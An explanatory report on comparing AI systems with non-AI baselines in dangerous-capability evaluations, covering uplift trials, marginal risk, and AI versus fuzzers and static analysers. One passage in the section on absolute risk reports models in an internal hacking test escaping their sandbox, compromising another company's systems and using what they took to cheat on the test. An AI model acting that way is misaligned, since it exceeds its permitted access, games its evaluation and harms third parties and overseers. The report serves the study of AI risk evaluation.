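# Non-AI baselines in dangerous-capability evaluations: cyber, biology and persuasion

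## Why does a claim about a dangerous capability need a non-AI baseline?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into computer networks, making a pathogen or manipulating people. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early account of the practice, distinguishes it from alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm. AI companies run dangerous-capability evaluations before release and tie safeguards to the results. Governments have begun to rely on them too. The EU AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and laws in New York and California require developers to report theirs publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

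A dangerous-capability evaluation usually produces a score, such as the share of hacking exercises that a model completes. The score alone does not show how much danger the model adds, because people could do a good deal of harm before language models existed, using search engines, textbooks, free hacking tools and help from other people. A non-AI baseline is the result that such tools, information sources or people achieve on the same task without the AI system. The difference between the model's score and that baseline is what AI adds.

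A study at Amazon shows how far the two can come apart. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had 527 people with little scientific training write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Some worked with an unreleased language model and others with an ordinary search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which were which. The experts put the model's instruction at expert level or above in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones. On that measure the two domains look alike. Against the search engine, though, only the radiological plans improved by enough to meet the study's standard, a statistically significant gain worth at least a tenth of the grading scale. Amazon then aimed its extra safeguards chiefly at the radiological domain, which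 the expert-level ratings would not have singled out. (Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades remain opinions about documents.)

### Uplift and replacement

Researchers can compare AI with a non-AI baseline in two ways, and the right one depends on the claim. "This model would help a novice make a pathogen" is a claim about uplift, which is how much better a person does with AI than with existing means alone. Researchers usually measure uplift in a randomised trial, which assigns people by chance either to use the AI or to join the control arm, the group that works without it. "This model finds flaws that existing software misses" calls for a replacement comparison, which tests AI working alone against the tool or person whose work it would take over. One such tool is a fuzzer, a program that feeds large numbers of altered inputs to software and checks for crashes.

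Uplift can be a difference or a ratio, and both depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of novices complete a harmful task with an AI system's help, 25% with only the internet, and 5% with no help, while experts succeed 60% of the time.

| Baseline | Success rate | 30% minus the baseline | 30% divided by the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with no help | 5% | +25 points | 6 |
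| Novices with the internet | 25% | +5 points | 1.2 |
| Experts | 60% | −30 points | 0.5 |

These rows are all correct, but they measure different things, and a developer or a critic could quote whichever suited them. Hardly any real attacker works without the internet, so the sixfold gain mostly measures the value of having any information at all. The internet row measures what AI adds, which is about five more successes for every hundred novices who would otherwise have used a search engine. The expert row compares different people, so it doesn't measure uplift. It shows whether a novice with AI could stand in for an expert, and here they could not.

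Until recently, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, companies could point to models scoring below experts on biology benchmarks as part of the case that the risk was low. That inference is weak because, as the table shows, a model can score 30 points below experts and still be a real help to non-experts. Non-experts may be the larger worry because there are so many more of them.

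If the AI working alone succeeded 40% of the time (another invented figure), the novices with AI, at 30%, would have done worse than the system they were using, perhaps because they overruled good advice or asked poor questions. A novice who simply handed the task to the AI would then do better than the trial suggests, and the replacement comparison with the experts would be −20 points rather than −30.

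The baseline also affects how large a study has to be. By the standard calculation, a trial needs about 35 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 5% to 30%, but about 1,250 in each arm for the same chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30%. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. A trial of that size, split evenly, would detect the five-point gain less than one time in ten. A realistic baseline such as internet search therefore requires a larger trial, and a finding of "no significant uplift" from a small one is weak evidence that there was none.

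### Where marginal risk came from

The call for baselines entered AI policy through a dispute about open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run without the developer monitoring their use. Critics pointed out that these models could produce accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and defenders replied that the same information was already on the internet. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, credits an earlier policy brief with the recommendation to consider marginal risk, the risk a system adds to that already posed by existing technology. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a procedure in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An analyst identifies the threat and the attacker, assesses existing defences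 and the size of the risk without open models, gives evidence of the risk the models add, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They considered those six insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They then applied the steps to two risks themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had long had fuzzers and free penetration-testing kits. The marginal risk from sexual images made without the subject's consent was considerable, in their view, because earlier tools demanded skill and the new models could produce pictures of a particular person on request. Their judgment on hacking dates from early 2024 and rested partly on a lack of known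 cases. By 2026, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, described AI that finds and exploits flaws faster than teams of human experts.

The reasoning is older than AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) traces a version of it to European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

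Marginal risk concerns society as a whole, defences included. A narrower quantity, one that an experiment can reach, is the subject of a 2026 proposal. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, want developers to measure "harmful capability uplift", the increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. They ask for at least three test conditions: people with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI alone, and people with the AI. Their main measure is the ratio

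U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people without it),

so that U = 1 means no uplift. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny.

The three conditions seem right, and the invented 40% above shows what the AI-alone condition can reveal. The ratio is more doubtful as a headline figure. When it compares success rates, it has a ceiling. If a quarter of people succeed with the internet, even a perfect AI yields only U = 4, so the value of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect of safety concern is unreachable. The ratio is also unstable when the baseline success rate is near zero. Some of the trials they list had arms of eight or ten people. If all ten people in a control arm fail, the true success rate could still be about one in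 four, since that rate would produce ten failures roughly one time in twenty. An infinite U from such a trial might therefore come from quite an ordinary baseline. Where experts grade plans on a scale, the ratio also depends on how the scale is numbered. A plan that improves from 4 to 6 on a scale of 0 to 10 gives 1.5, but the same improvement gives 1.4 if the scale is numbered 1 to 11. Reporting the success rates next to the ratio would solve most of these problems.

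Vaccaro and colleagues found only nine public evaluations of people using language models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, and only one released its data. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so they would reverse the usual statistical priorities. Trials would be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and a claim of safety would require showing that the effect lies within limits fixed in advance. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools.

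### What makes a comparison fair

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for gains by bad actors on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The paper offers a template for a sound claim, which includes the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect with its margin of error, the comparison, and the period of the study. In the invented example, the claim would be that among novices attempting this task over two weeks, access to the AI raised the success rate by five percentage points compared with internet search, with a stated margin of error. "The model gives a sixfold uplift" does not meet this standard because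 it leaves out the comparison.

Both sides of a comparison need the same task, time, budget, incentive and scoring, but reports often omit the details readers need to check this. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that developers do not report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a full plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, therefore asks developers to state how long the human participants had, whether motivation was a problem, and how the human test differed from the AI's. One difference it mentions is grading people only on questions in their own field, which raises the human score and would make an AI that answered every question look worse than it is.

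Incentive is probably the hardest condition to meet. A volunteer paid a flat fee gives up sooner than someone with a grievance and a year to spare. Researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students and professionals, whose motives and constraints, as Paskov and colleagues point out, differ systematically from those of real attackers. Money can reduce these differences. The forum post *dangerous capability tests should be harder* proposes giving each participant $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage workshop and perhaps three months, with a large payment for success. The test would compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet.

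An evaluation that compares an AI system with a tool it might replace should test both on equal terms. If the AI system gets a thousand attempts at finding bugs in a program, the fuzzer should get computing time that costs as much as those attempts. The scoring has to count false alarms as well as real bugs.

The baseline must also be something the relevant attacker would actually use. CSIS compares this to a ladder that already has some rungs in place for each actor. A novice has a search engine, whereas a state weapons programme has scientists, materials and laboratories, so the same model may add a great deal for one and almost nothing for the other. A result for novices therefore does not apply to trained virologists, who need a separate trial. Participants in the control arm must also use only the baseline tools. If they have an internet connection, they can open a chatbot in another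 tab, which shrinks the measured gap, and search engines now include AI too.

### When the absolute level matters

Some critics reject the marginal approach outright. The newsletter post *marginal risk is bs* imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month. The post argues that finding a second laboratory just as careless would not make the first one's conduct acceptable. A commenter on the post gives another hypothetical, in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of doing so. The risk of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.3% with three, so the third could truthfully claim to add less than three percentage points.

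That argument is strong against one baseline, the AI models that competitors have already released. Williams and colleagues found that the safety policies of at least six companies refer to this baseline in some form, and they remark that no aviation company would persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The argument has much less force against a non-AI baseline. Compared with a world in which nobody builds such systems, the third developer's product is part of an 89-point increase, all of which the comparison counts.

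A second objection does apply to non-AI baselines, which is that the risk from existing technology may already be intolerable. If the task in the invented example were releasing a lethal pathogen, and a quarter of novices could do it with a search engine, that would be an emergency even if AI added little. Even a far lower baseline might be too high. Aviation sets an absolute limit for this reason, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes. Failures that would prevent safe flight and landing may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, whatever earlier aircraft achieved. Williams and colleagues point out that the absolute level of risk from AI is harder to measure than the marginal one, because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. Comparison with a non-AI baseline also helps to decide who should act. For the case where both arms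 succeed, *dangerous capability tests should be harder* concludes that this "seems bad" but that safeguards on AI models would probably not reduce the danger. Controls on materials, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, might reduce it.

Uplift cannot be measured when no human is using the system. Kapoor and colleagues explicitly excluded scenarios in which AI itself takes control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most leading developers now test for abilities relevant to those scenarios, including deception and self-copying. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a case that did not involve a human attacker. According to CSIS, models taking an internal hacking test broke out of their closed environment, reached the internet and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. An evaluator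 can still ask whether a skilled human intruder could have done the same, which is a replacement comparison. But the number of attacks by humans depends on how many people have both the skill and the wish to attack, and in this case nobody had asked for an attack.

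## Does AI find software flaws that fuzzers miss?

Fuzzers are the obvious baseline for AI systems that search software for flaws. Large software projects already use them, they are free, and attackers can run them as easily as defenders can. AI systems have found flaws that fuzzers had missed for years, but there is far less evidence on whether AI would find more flaws than a fuzzer on the same code.

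### How fuzzing works

A fuzzer needs a harness, a short piece of code that passes inputs to the part of the program under test, and a few sample inputs, or seeds, such as small image files. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop that most modern fuzzers follow. The fuzzer picks an input from its queue, mutates it by changing some of the bytes, and runs the program on the result. It adds the mutated input to the queue if the program does something new, and discards it otherwise. The fuzzer repeats this loop, often hundreds of times a second.

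A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps an input if it makes the program execute code that no earlier input reached. Suppose a program processes a file only if the first four bytes have particular values. Guessing all four at random would take about four billion attempts. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code, so the fuzzer can keep that byte and work on the next. That takes about 256 attempts per byte, or about a thousand in all (somewhat more in practice, since the fuzzer also has to change the right byte).

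A fuzzer detects crashes, but many memory errors, such as reading past the end of a block of data, do not crash a program by themselves. Developers therefore build the program with a sanitizer, a set of extra checks that stop it as soon as such an error occurs. The resulting failure is good evidence of a flaw because anyone can rerun the same input and see it again.

One flaw can cause thousands of crashes, so the last step is to remove duplicates. Fuzzers usually group crashes by the path the program took or by the functions that were running, but neither method is reliable. When Klees and colleagues fuzzed a small program called cxxfilt, the fuzzer counted 57,142 crashing inputs as unique, but nine fixes dealt with all of them.

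Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously fuzzes more than 1,300 open-source projects for free, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*. Google (2017) reported that the service often caught new bugs within hours of their introduction and had already found 17 security flaws in the video library FFmpeg. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 bugs from 316 projects and concluded that the service often finds bugs quickly and that developers often fix them quickly.

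### What fuzzers reach poorly

Some flaws survive because the fuzzing was poor. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. The project had only two fuzzing harnesses, which reached about 19% of its code. Other programs depend on libraries that nobody has enrolled in OSS-Fuzz, and some enrolled projects are not fuzzed because they fail to build.

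Fuzzers would miss some flaws even with better harnesses. In an example from GitHub, a web server divides by a number calculated from a field the visitor controls, and it crashes only if the field is exactly 4,312. A fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without finding the problem, and coverage feedback could not help because every other value runs the same lines of code. Fuzzers also have trouble finding flaws that depend on the order in which parts of a program run, require enormous inputs (one in the library libxml2 needs more than two gigabytes), or take more than a fraction of a second to cause a failure.

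Ordinary fuzzers detect crashes, so they miss logic errors that do not cause one, such as a program showing one customer another customer's bank statement. Fuzzing can catch some wrong results, such as an arithmetic error that Google reported in the encryption library OpenSSL, but only if someone first supplies a way to recognise a wrong answer.

### The Mythos Preview findings

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving the model a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asking it to find a vulnerability. Each copy of the model started from a different file. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report.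 Two of its discoveries became the standard examples of AI finding flaws that older methods had missed.

The FFmpeg flaw was 16 years old. FFmpeg numbered the sections of each video frame, but it also used one number to mean "no section here". Ordinary video has a handful of sections per frame. In a frame with more than 65,000, a real section could get that number, and the program would then write to memory it should not touch. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

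That figure matters more than the flaw's age because it shows that fuzzers did reach the line, which rules out the GStreamer explanation. They probably never reached it with enough sections, and coverage feedback would not have pushed them to try more, since a frame with fifty sections runs much the same code as a frame with five. The flaw looks like a real-life version of GitHub's web server. However, Anthropic does not say which tools it counted or how long they ran, and Carlini and colleagues did not run a fuzzer alongside the model. They also judged the flaw hard to exploit and did not rate it critical.

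The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and more serious, since it let an attacker crash a machine remotely. It was in the code that handles internet connections, where an out-of-range number could satisfy two conditions that should have been incompatible. VentureBeat wrote that fuzzers had run against this code, but Carlini and colleagues do not say so in their account. Their account shows that human reviewers missed the flaw on a project famous for its security, so it is evidence against human review as a baseline rather than fuzzing.

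Carlini and colleagues also ran the model on about 7,000 entry points into projects from OSS-Fuzz. It caused 595 crashes at the two lowest of five severity levels and took full control of ten fully patched programs. Two earlier Claude models had each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at those levels. This comparison measures progress between models, but not what a fuzzer would have found with the same effort.

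### Why old flaws are a biased sample

When an AI system finds flaws that survived years of fuzzing, it shows that the two methods complement each other, but not which one finds more. The surviving flaws are, by selection, ones that fuzzers are bad at finding. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws, and its developers fix the 80 that years of fuzzing uncover. An AI system that can find half of all flaws, whatever their type, then finds 10 of the remaining 20. The AI appears to beat fuzzing 10 to 0, but on the original program it would have found 50 flaws to fuzzing's 80.

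This invalidates a replacement claim, such as "AI is better than fuzzing", but weakens a claim about marginal risk much less. Someone attacking FFmpeg today faces code that has already been through all that fuzzing, so the ten flaws in the example are exactly what AI adds. The baseline should still be the best fuzzing an attacker could manage, which in GStreamer's case was much better than the fuzzing the project had.

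The same bias affects the most careful recent study of heavily fuzzed code. In *REVELIO*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a cheap model proposes memory errors, a stronger one tries to write an input that triggers each error, and a sanitizer checks whether the input worked. They ran it on seven randomly chosen projects that OSS-Fuzz had tested for five to eight years, and it found 19 new vulnerabilities in about an hour per project. Developers fixed ten of them within about two weeks.

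Revelio triggered these flaws through the projects' existing harnesses, so a fuzzer could in principle have produced the same inputs. One flaw in OpenEXR, an image library, had lasted ten years. To reach it, an input had to pass several layers of checks and then contain an entry longer than 255 bytes followed by one shorter than two bytes. But Hou and colleagues do not report how much of each project's code the fuzzers had covered. For Poppler, one of the seven projects, GitHub puts coverage at about 60%, so "eight years of fuzzing" may never have run a large part of the code.

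Hou and colleagues also measured what Revelio misses, which few AI studies do. They took 100 known flaws from a benchmark called CyberGym, told the system which file each was in, and found that it detected 69. They compared this with a study in which AFL++, a leading fuzzer, found only a third of the flaws in another benchmark, and suggested that AI performs significantly better than fuzzing, though they acknowledged that the two figures are not directly comparable. However, CyberGym takes its flaws from the records of OSS-Fuzz, so fuzzers had already found all 100. The comparison on this sample is therefore as biased towards fuzzing as the one on old flaws is towards AI.

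AI searches also miss flaws. Google's Big Sleep, one of the first AI agents to find flaws in real software, has found vulnerabilities in the database SQLite and the browser Chromium. Google has not disclosed how it works. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Big Sleep found a flaw in one of the compilers inside Chromium's JavaScript engine. A flaw with the same pattern in a second compiler there went undiscovered until another AI system, AFuzz, found it. This does not show that AFuzz is better than Big Sleep, for the same reason that the FFmpeg flaw does not show that Mythos Preview is better than fuzzing.

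### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US military's research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, came closest to a fair comparison. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the final, which seven of 42 teams reached. Their systems searched real open-source projects for 63 known flaws, most of which the organisers had written for the competition so that no model could have seen them in training. Each team had $85,000 for computing, $50,000 for access to language models and about 143 hours, and its system ran without human help. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account, reports that the systems could use the internet only to reach the approved models and the resources they needed to build their software.

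Because all seven systems combined language models with fuzzers, their scores don't show how much the AI contributed, so Zhang and colleagues later tested plain fuzzers on the same flaws. They used 16 processor cores for up to six hours per harness and pooled the results of three runs. The fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java programs tend to require inputs that follow complicated rules, and OSS-Fuzz supplies poorer seeds for them.

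Six of the AI systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that the plain fuzzers had missed. Together they found 22 distinct flaws of this kind, 14 of them in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in tasks that involved checking a recent code change, where a language model can read the changed lines and work out what input would break them. Others were behind compression or URL encoding, which defeats random mutation. The AI systems also missed flaws that the plain fuzzers found, mostly for mundane reasons. For example, the Wireshark project needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably caused two of the systems to fail.

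The fuzzers had some advantages in this comparison. Zhang and colleagues ran them on harnesses that could reach a flaw, whereas the competing systems had to work on dozens of projects at once. The organisers also deliberately made three of the C projects, which contained 21 of the 40 C flaws, easy for fuzzers, in order to test how well systems repaired flaws. The Java result, however, probably understates what fuzzers could do with good seeds.

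In *FuzzingBrain V2*, Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) later tested a new AI system on the same 40 C flaws. They compared it with the competition entries and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, but not with a plain fuzzer. The table adds the fuzzing result from Zhang and colleagues.

| System | C flaws found (of 40) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain V2 | 36 | Given the right harness; up to 2 or 4 hours |
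| Plain fuzzing | 30 | Given the right harness; up to 6 hours, three runs pooled |
| Atlantis, the competition winner | 29 | Full competition |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 26 | Given the right harness; up to 2 hours with human guidance |

A general coding agent found 65% of these flaws, slightly worse than plain fuzzing, which uses no AI. Without the row for plain fuzzing, the agent's result would sound alarming.

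FuzzingBrain V2 found more flaws than plain fuzzing, but its lead is uncertain. It missed four of the 40 flaws, and Zhang and colleagues list at least three of those among the flaws that fuzzing can find. So it found nine or ten flaws that fuzzing missed, and missed three or four that fuzzing found. By McNemar's test, the usual one for paired results, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 15% to 18% of the time if the methods were equally good. Sheng and colleagues had also entered an earlier version in the competition, where it found 14 of the 40, so they built the new one knowing what the test contained. Still, the new version solved two problems involving scrambled or encrypted inputs that neither the plain fuzzers nor any system in the final had solved. Together, the two methods would have found at least 39 of the 40 flaws, which is the best evidence so far that they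 complement each other.

Sheng and colleagues also tested their system with different parts switched off. It still found 35 flaws without the background fuzzer, but took roughly twice as long. Without the part in which the model picks a suspicious piece of code and directs a fuzzer at it, the total fell to 19, so most of the gain came from a model and a fuzzer working together. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds the same division of labour more widely: AI agents write harnesses and seeds, and conventional software runs them.

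All these systems used models from 2025 or earlier. Mythos Preview and its successors would probably miss fewer of the 40, but Anthropic has not published a comparison with fuzzers on this set.

### The rules that fuzzing researchers set themselves

Fuzzing researchers went through a similar period of unreliable claims. Klees and colleagues examined 32 papers that proposed better fuzzers and found problems with every paper's evaluation. They recommended that researchers compare a new fuzzer with a named baseline on a varied set of programs, using different seeds and many runs of at least 24 hours each (they used 30). They also recommended counting real bugs instead of crashes and applying a statistical test.

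Their experiments show why each rule is needed. On one program, a single run of the fuzzer AFL produced over 1,200 crashing inputs, and a single run of the newer fuzzer AFLFast produced about 800. Over 30 runs, the medians were about 400 for AFL and 1,250 for AFLFast, which reverses the result. In another test on the same program, AFL was ahead after six hours but behind after 24. The choice of seed mattered just as much. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file. When the seed was a small real file, it found 24 and AFL found 23.

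Many researchers ignored the advice. *SoK: Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 papers published between 2018 and 2023 and found that 63% used no statistical test and 55% used fewer than ten runs in at least one experiment. Some researchers who did use a test had too few runs for it to show a significant difference. With three runs of each fuzzer, the most popular test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even if every run of one fuzzer beats every run of the other. Counts of new vulnerabilities were also unreliable, since developers had fixed or acknowledged only 43% of the 339 officially numbered vulnerabilities claimed in 35 papers.

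AI evaluations mostly do worse than the fuzzing papers did.

| Study | Plain fuzzer on the same targets | Repeated runs | Longest run | Statistical test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | No | Many, pooled into one search | Not reported | No |
| Hou and colleagues | No | None reported | Under 2 hours on the seven projects | No |
| Sheng and colleagues | No | None reported | 4 hours | No |
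| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Three, pooled | 6 hours | No |
| *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback* (2025) | Yes, AFL++ | Ten | 24 to 72 hours | Yes |

The study that follows the rules most closely, *Hybrid Fuzzing with LLM-Guided Input Mutation and Semantic Feedback*, tests a fuzzer that uses a language model to generate new inputs. It reports a statistically significant improvement over AFL++ overall. But on a program that measures encryption speed and reads almost no complex input, the model raised coverage by less than 1%, and neither method found any bugs. Developers can use results like this to see where AI is not worth using, which they can't learn from a list of discoveries.

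Some of the rules for testing fuzzers need adapting for language models. A 24-hour minimum makes little sense for an agent that stops when it has written its report, so evaluators could plot the number of flaws found against the money spent. Repetition matters as much for language models as for fuzzers, because both behave randomly. Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times but pooled the results, so we can't tell whether another thousand runs would have found the same flaw. The equivalent of a fuzzer's seed is whatever the evaluator tells the model at the start, such as the name of the faulty file.

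A fair trial would use code too new for anyone to have fuzzed, and would run the AI system and a well-configured fuzzer at least ten times each, with the same harnesses and budget. Counting the flaws that both miss is hard because nobody knows how many flaws new code contains. Organisers can plant flaws, as DARPA's did, but Schloegel and colleagues warn that artificially inserted bugs are often shallow and easy for fuzzers to find. Organisers could instead wait a year or two and count the flaws that other people report, but none of the studies in the table did that. The comparison also largely omits logic errors, where a system that can read code ought to have its greatest advantage over a fuzzer. Carlini and colleagues report some, including ways to get past the login of web applications, but did not measure how many the model missed. The other four studies relied on crashes and sanitizers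 to confirm their findings, and most logic errors trigger neither.

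## Does AI beat static analysers once false alarms are counted?

A static analyser searches source code for flaws without running it. It needs no harness, it can examine code that a fuzzer never reaches, and it can report flaws that don't cause a crash. But a fuzzer produces an input that makes the program fail, whereas a static analyser produces only a warning that somebody has to check, so a comparison with AI has to count false alarms as well as discoveries. Recent AI systems usually find more known flaws than static analysers. The evidence that AI also raises fewer false alarms is weaker, and much of it comes from companies that sell AI scanners.

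### How static analysers work

Static analysers apply rules written by experts. The simplest rules describe a suspicious pattern, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. Semgrep, a widely used analyser, works mainly by matching such patterns. CodeQL converts a program into a database and runs its rules as queries (Li, Jiang and colleagues, *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, 2026).

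More elaborate rules trace data through the program. They list sources, where an outsider's data comes in, sinks, where hostile data could do damage, and sanitisers, the steps that make data safe. The analyser warns about any route from a source to a sink that doesn't pass through a sanitiser. Suppose an online shop pastes whatever a customer types in the search box straight into a database command. The customer could type a command of their own and read other people's orders. This flaw is called SQL injection, and the analyser looks for the route from the search box to the database.

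False alarms arise when code is safe for a reason the analyser's rules don't cover. When Li and colleagues ran CodeQL on gpac, a multimedia program, it produced 6,345 warnings. Of these, 4,827 flagged code that used a function's result without checking that it was valid, but gpac's developers had written those functions to always return valid results. Gaps in the rules also cause analysers to miss real flaws. The Linux kernel has its own function for reserving memory for network packets, but CodeQL's built-in rules recognise only the standard memory functions, so CodeQL missed a case where the kernel never released that memory.

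No program can decide in every case whether another program has a flaw, so an analyser has to err towards false alarms or missed flaws, and some do both. *SBVUL* (Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test of five analysers on 112 memory errors in C and C++. CodeQL found the most, 31, but only 0.24% of its reports matched a known bug. Some of the other reports may have been real flaws that nobody had recorded. Analysers do no better on AI-written code. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that their warnings were barely better than chance at identifying insecure programs.

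### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Three measures describe a detector's errors:

- Precision = real flaws reported ÷ all findings reported
- Recall = real flaws reported ÷ all real flaws present
- False positive rate = sound items flagged ÷ all sound items

Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 20 are flawed. A detector catches 80% of the flawed functions and flags 1% of the sound ones.

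| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Sound functions | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |

If 20 of 10,000 functions are flawed, a detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags about 116 functions, of which only 16 are flawed. Its precision is therefore about 14%. Sound functions outnumber flawed ones by 499 to 1, so even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real findings. For at least half of its findings to be real, the detector could flag at most 16 sound functions, a false positive rate of 0.16%.

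Precision therefore depends on how common flaws are in the test. If 2,000 of the 10,000 functions were flawed, the same detector would report 1,600 real flaws and 80 false ones, and its precision would be 95%. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes a specialised security model, reports 90% precision and a 9.7% false positive rate for that model. Those figures imply that about half the test samples were flawed. In the original program, with 20 flaws in 10,000 functions, the model would find about 17 flaws and raise about 970 false alarms, so less than 2% of its findings would be real.

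### Why bug hunts have no false positive rate

Calculating a false positive rate requires a count of the sound items. Nobody can make that count in a search of real software, because nobody knows which of the unflagged code is sound, and because an "item" could be a line, a function or a file.

*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), a study by the company that makes Semgrep, tested two coding agents on 11 open-source Python applications. The agents searched for six kinds of flaw, and the company's researchers checked all 445 findings. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, reported 330 flaws, of which 46 (14%) were real. OpenAI's Codex, running o4-mini, reported 115, of which 21 (18%) were real. Semgrep calls the remaining 86% and 82% the "false positive rate", but these figures are the share of reports that were wrong, which is one minus precision.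 Claude Code raised 284 false alarms in about 7,000 files and 800,000 lines of code, so its false positive rate would be about 4% if counted by file and about 0.04% if counted by line.

The confusion matters when a figure comes without a definition. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks saw a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and other leading models. That is a good result if 30% of the findings were false, but if the models flagged 30% of sound functions, they would raise about 3,000 false alarms in the example above. Palo Alto Networks presumably meant the share of findings.

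The 2025 agents had different strengths and weaknesses from static analysers. Claude Code was relatively good at finding missing permission checks, which let a user open somebody else's record by changing a number in the web address (13 of 59 reports were real). It was poor at finding SQL injection (2 of 38), which requires the kind of tracing that static analysers were built for. It was also inconsistent, producing 3, 6 and 11 findings in three identical runs on one application. Semgrep did not report how its own analyser performed on the same applications, so the study shows that the agents had a high rate of false alarms, but not that their rate was higher than the baseline's.

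### Flawed code and its patched version

Researchers can count false alarms using a test set that contains functions with known flaws and developers' fixed version of each. They treat the fixed versions as free of flaws.

Pinzger and colleagues gave AI agents 200 pairs of flawed and patched functions from C and C++ projects, and let the agents search the rest of each project for context. With Claude Opus 5.5, the best of four models, the system flagged 94% of the flawed functions but also 54% of the patched ones. It judged both versions correctly in 42% of pairs, compared with 34% for the best earlier system. It flagged 73% of the flawed functions for the right reason. At these rates, if 3% of the functions in a program were flawed, only about one flag in 25 would identify a real flaw and explain it correctly.

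That calculation is probably too pessimistic for ordinary code. A patched function is the hardest sound function to classify, since it often contains the same dangerous operation as before, with one extra check in front of it. It may also contain another, undiscovered flaw, in which case a correct warning would count as a false alarm. Still, the test shows whether a model can distinguish a real flaw from code that only looks risky.

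Many detectors tend to flag code whether or not it is flawed. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) describes a multi-agent AI system that caught 82 of 100 flawed samples but also flagged 86 of 102 fixed ones. Its precision was 49%, about the same as flagging samples at random. F1, the most common headline score, can hide this problem. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) points out that a program that flags everything scores 0.67 out of 1 on a balanced set of pairs.

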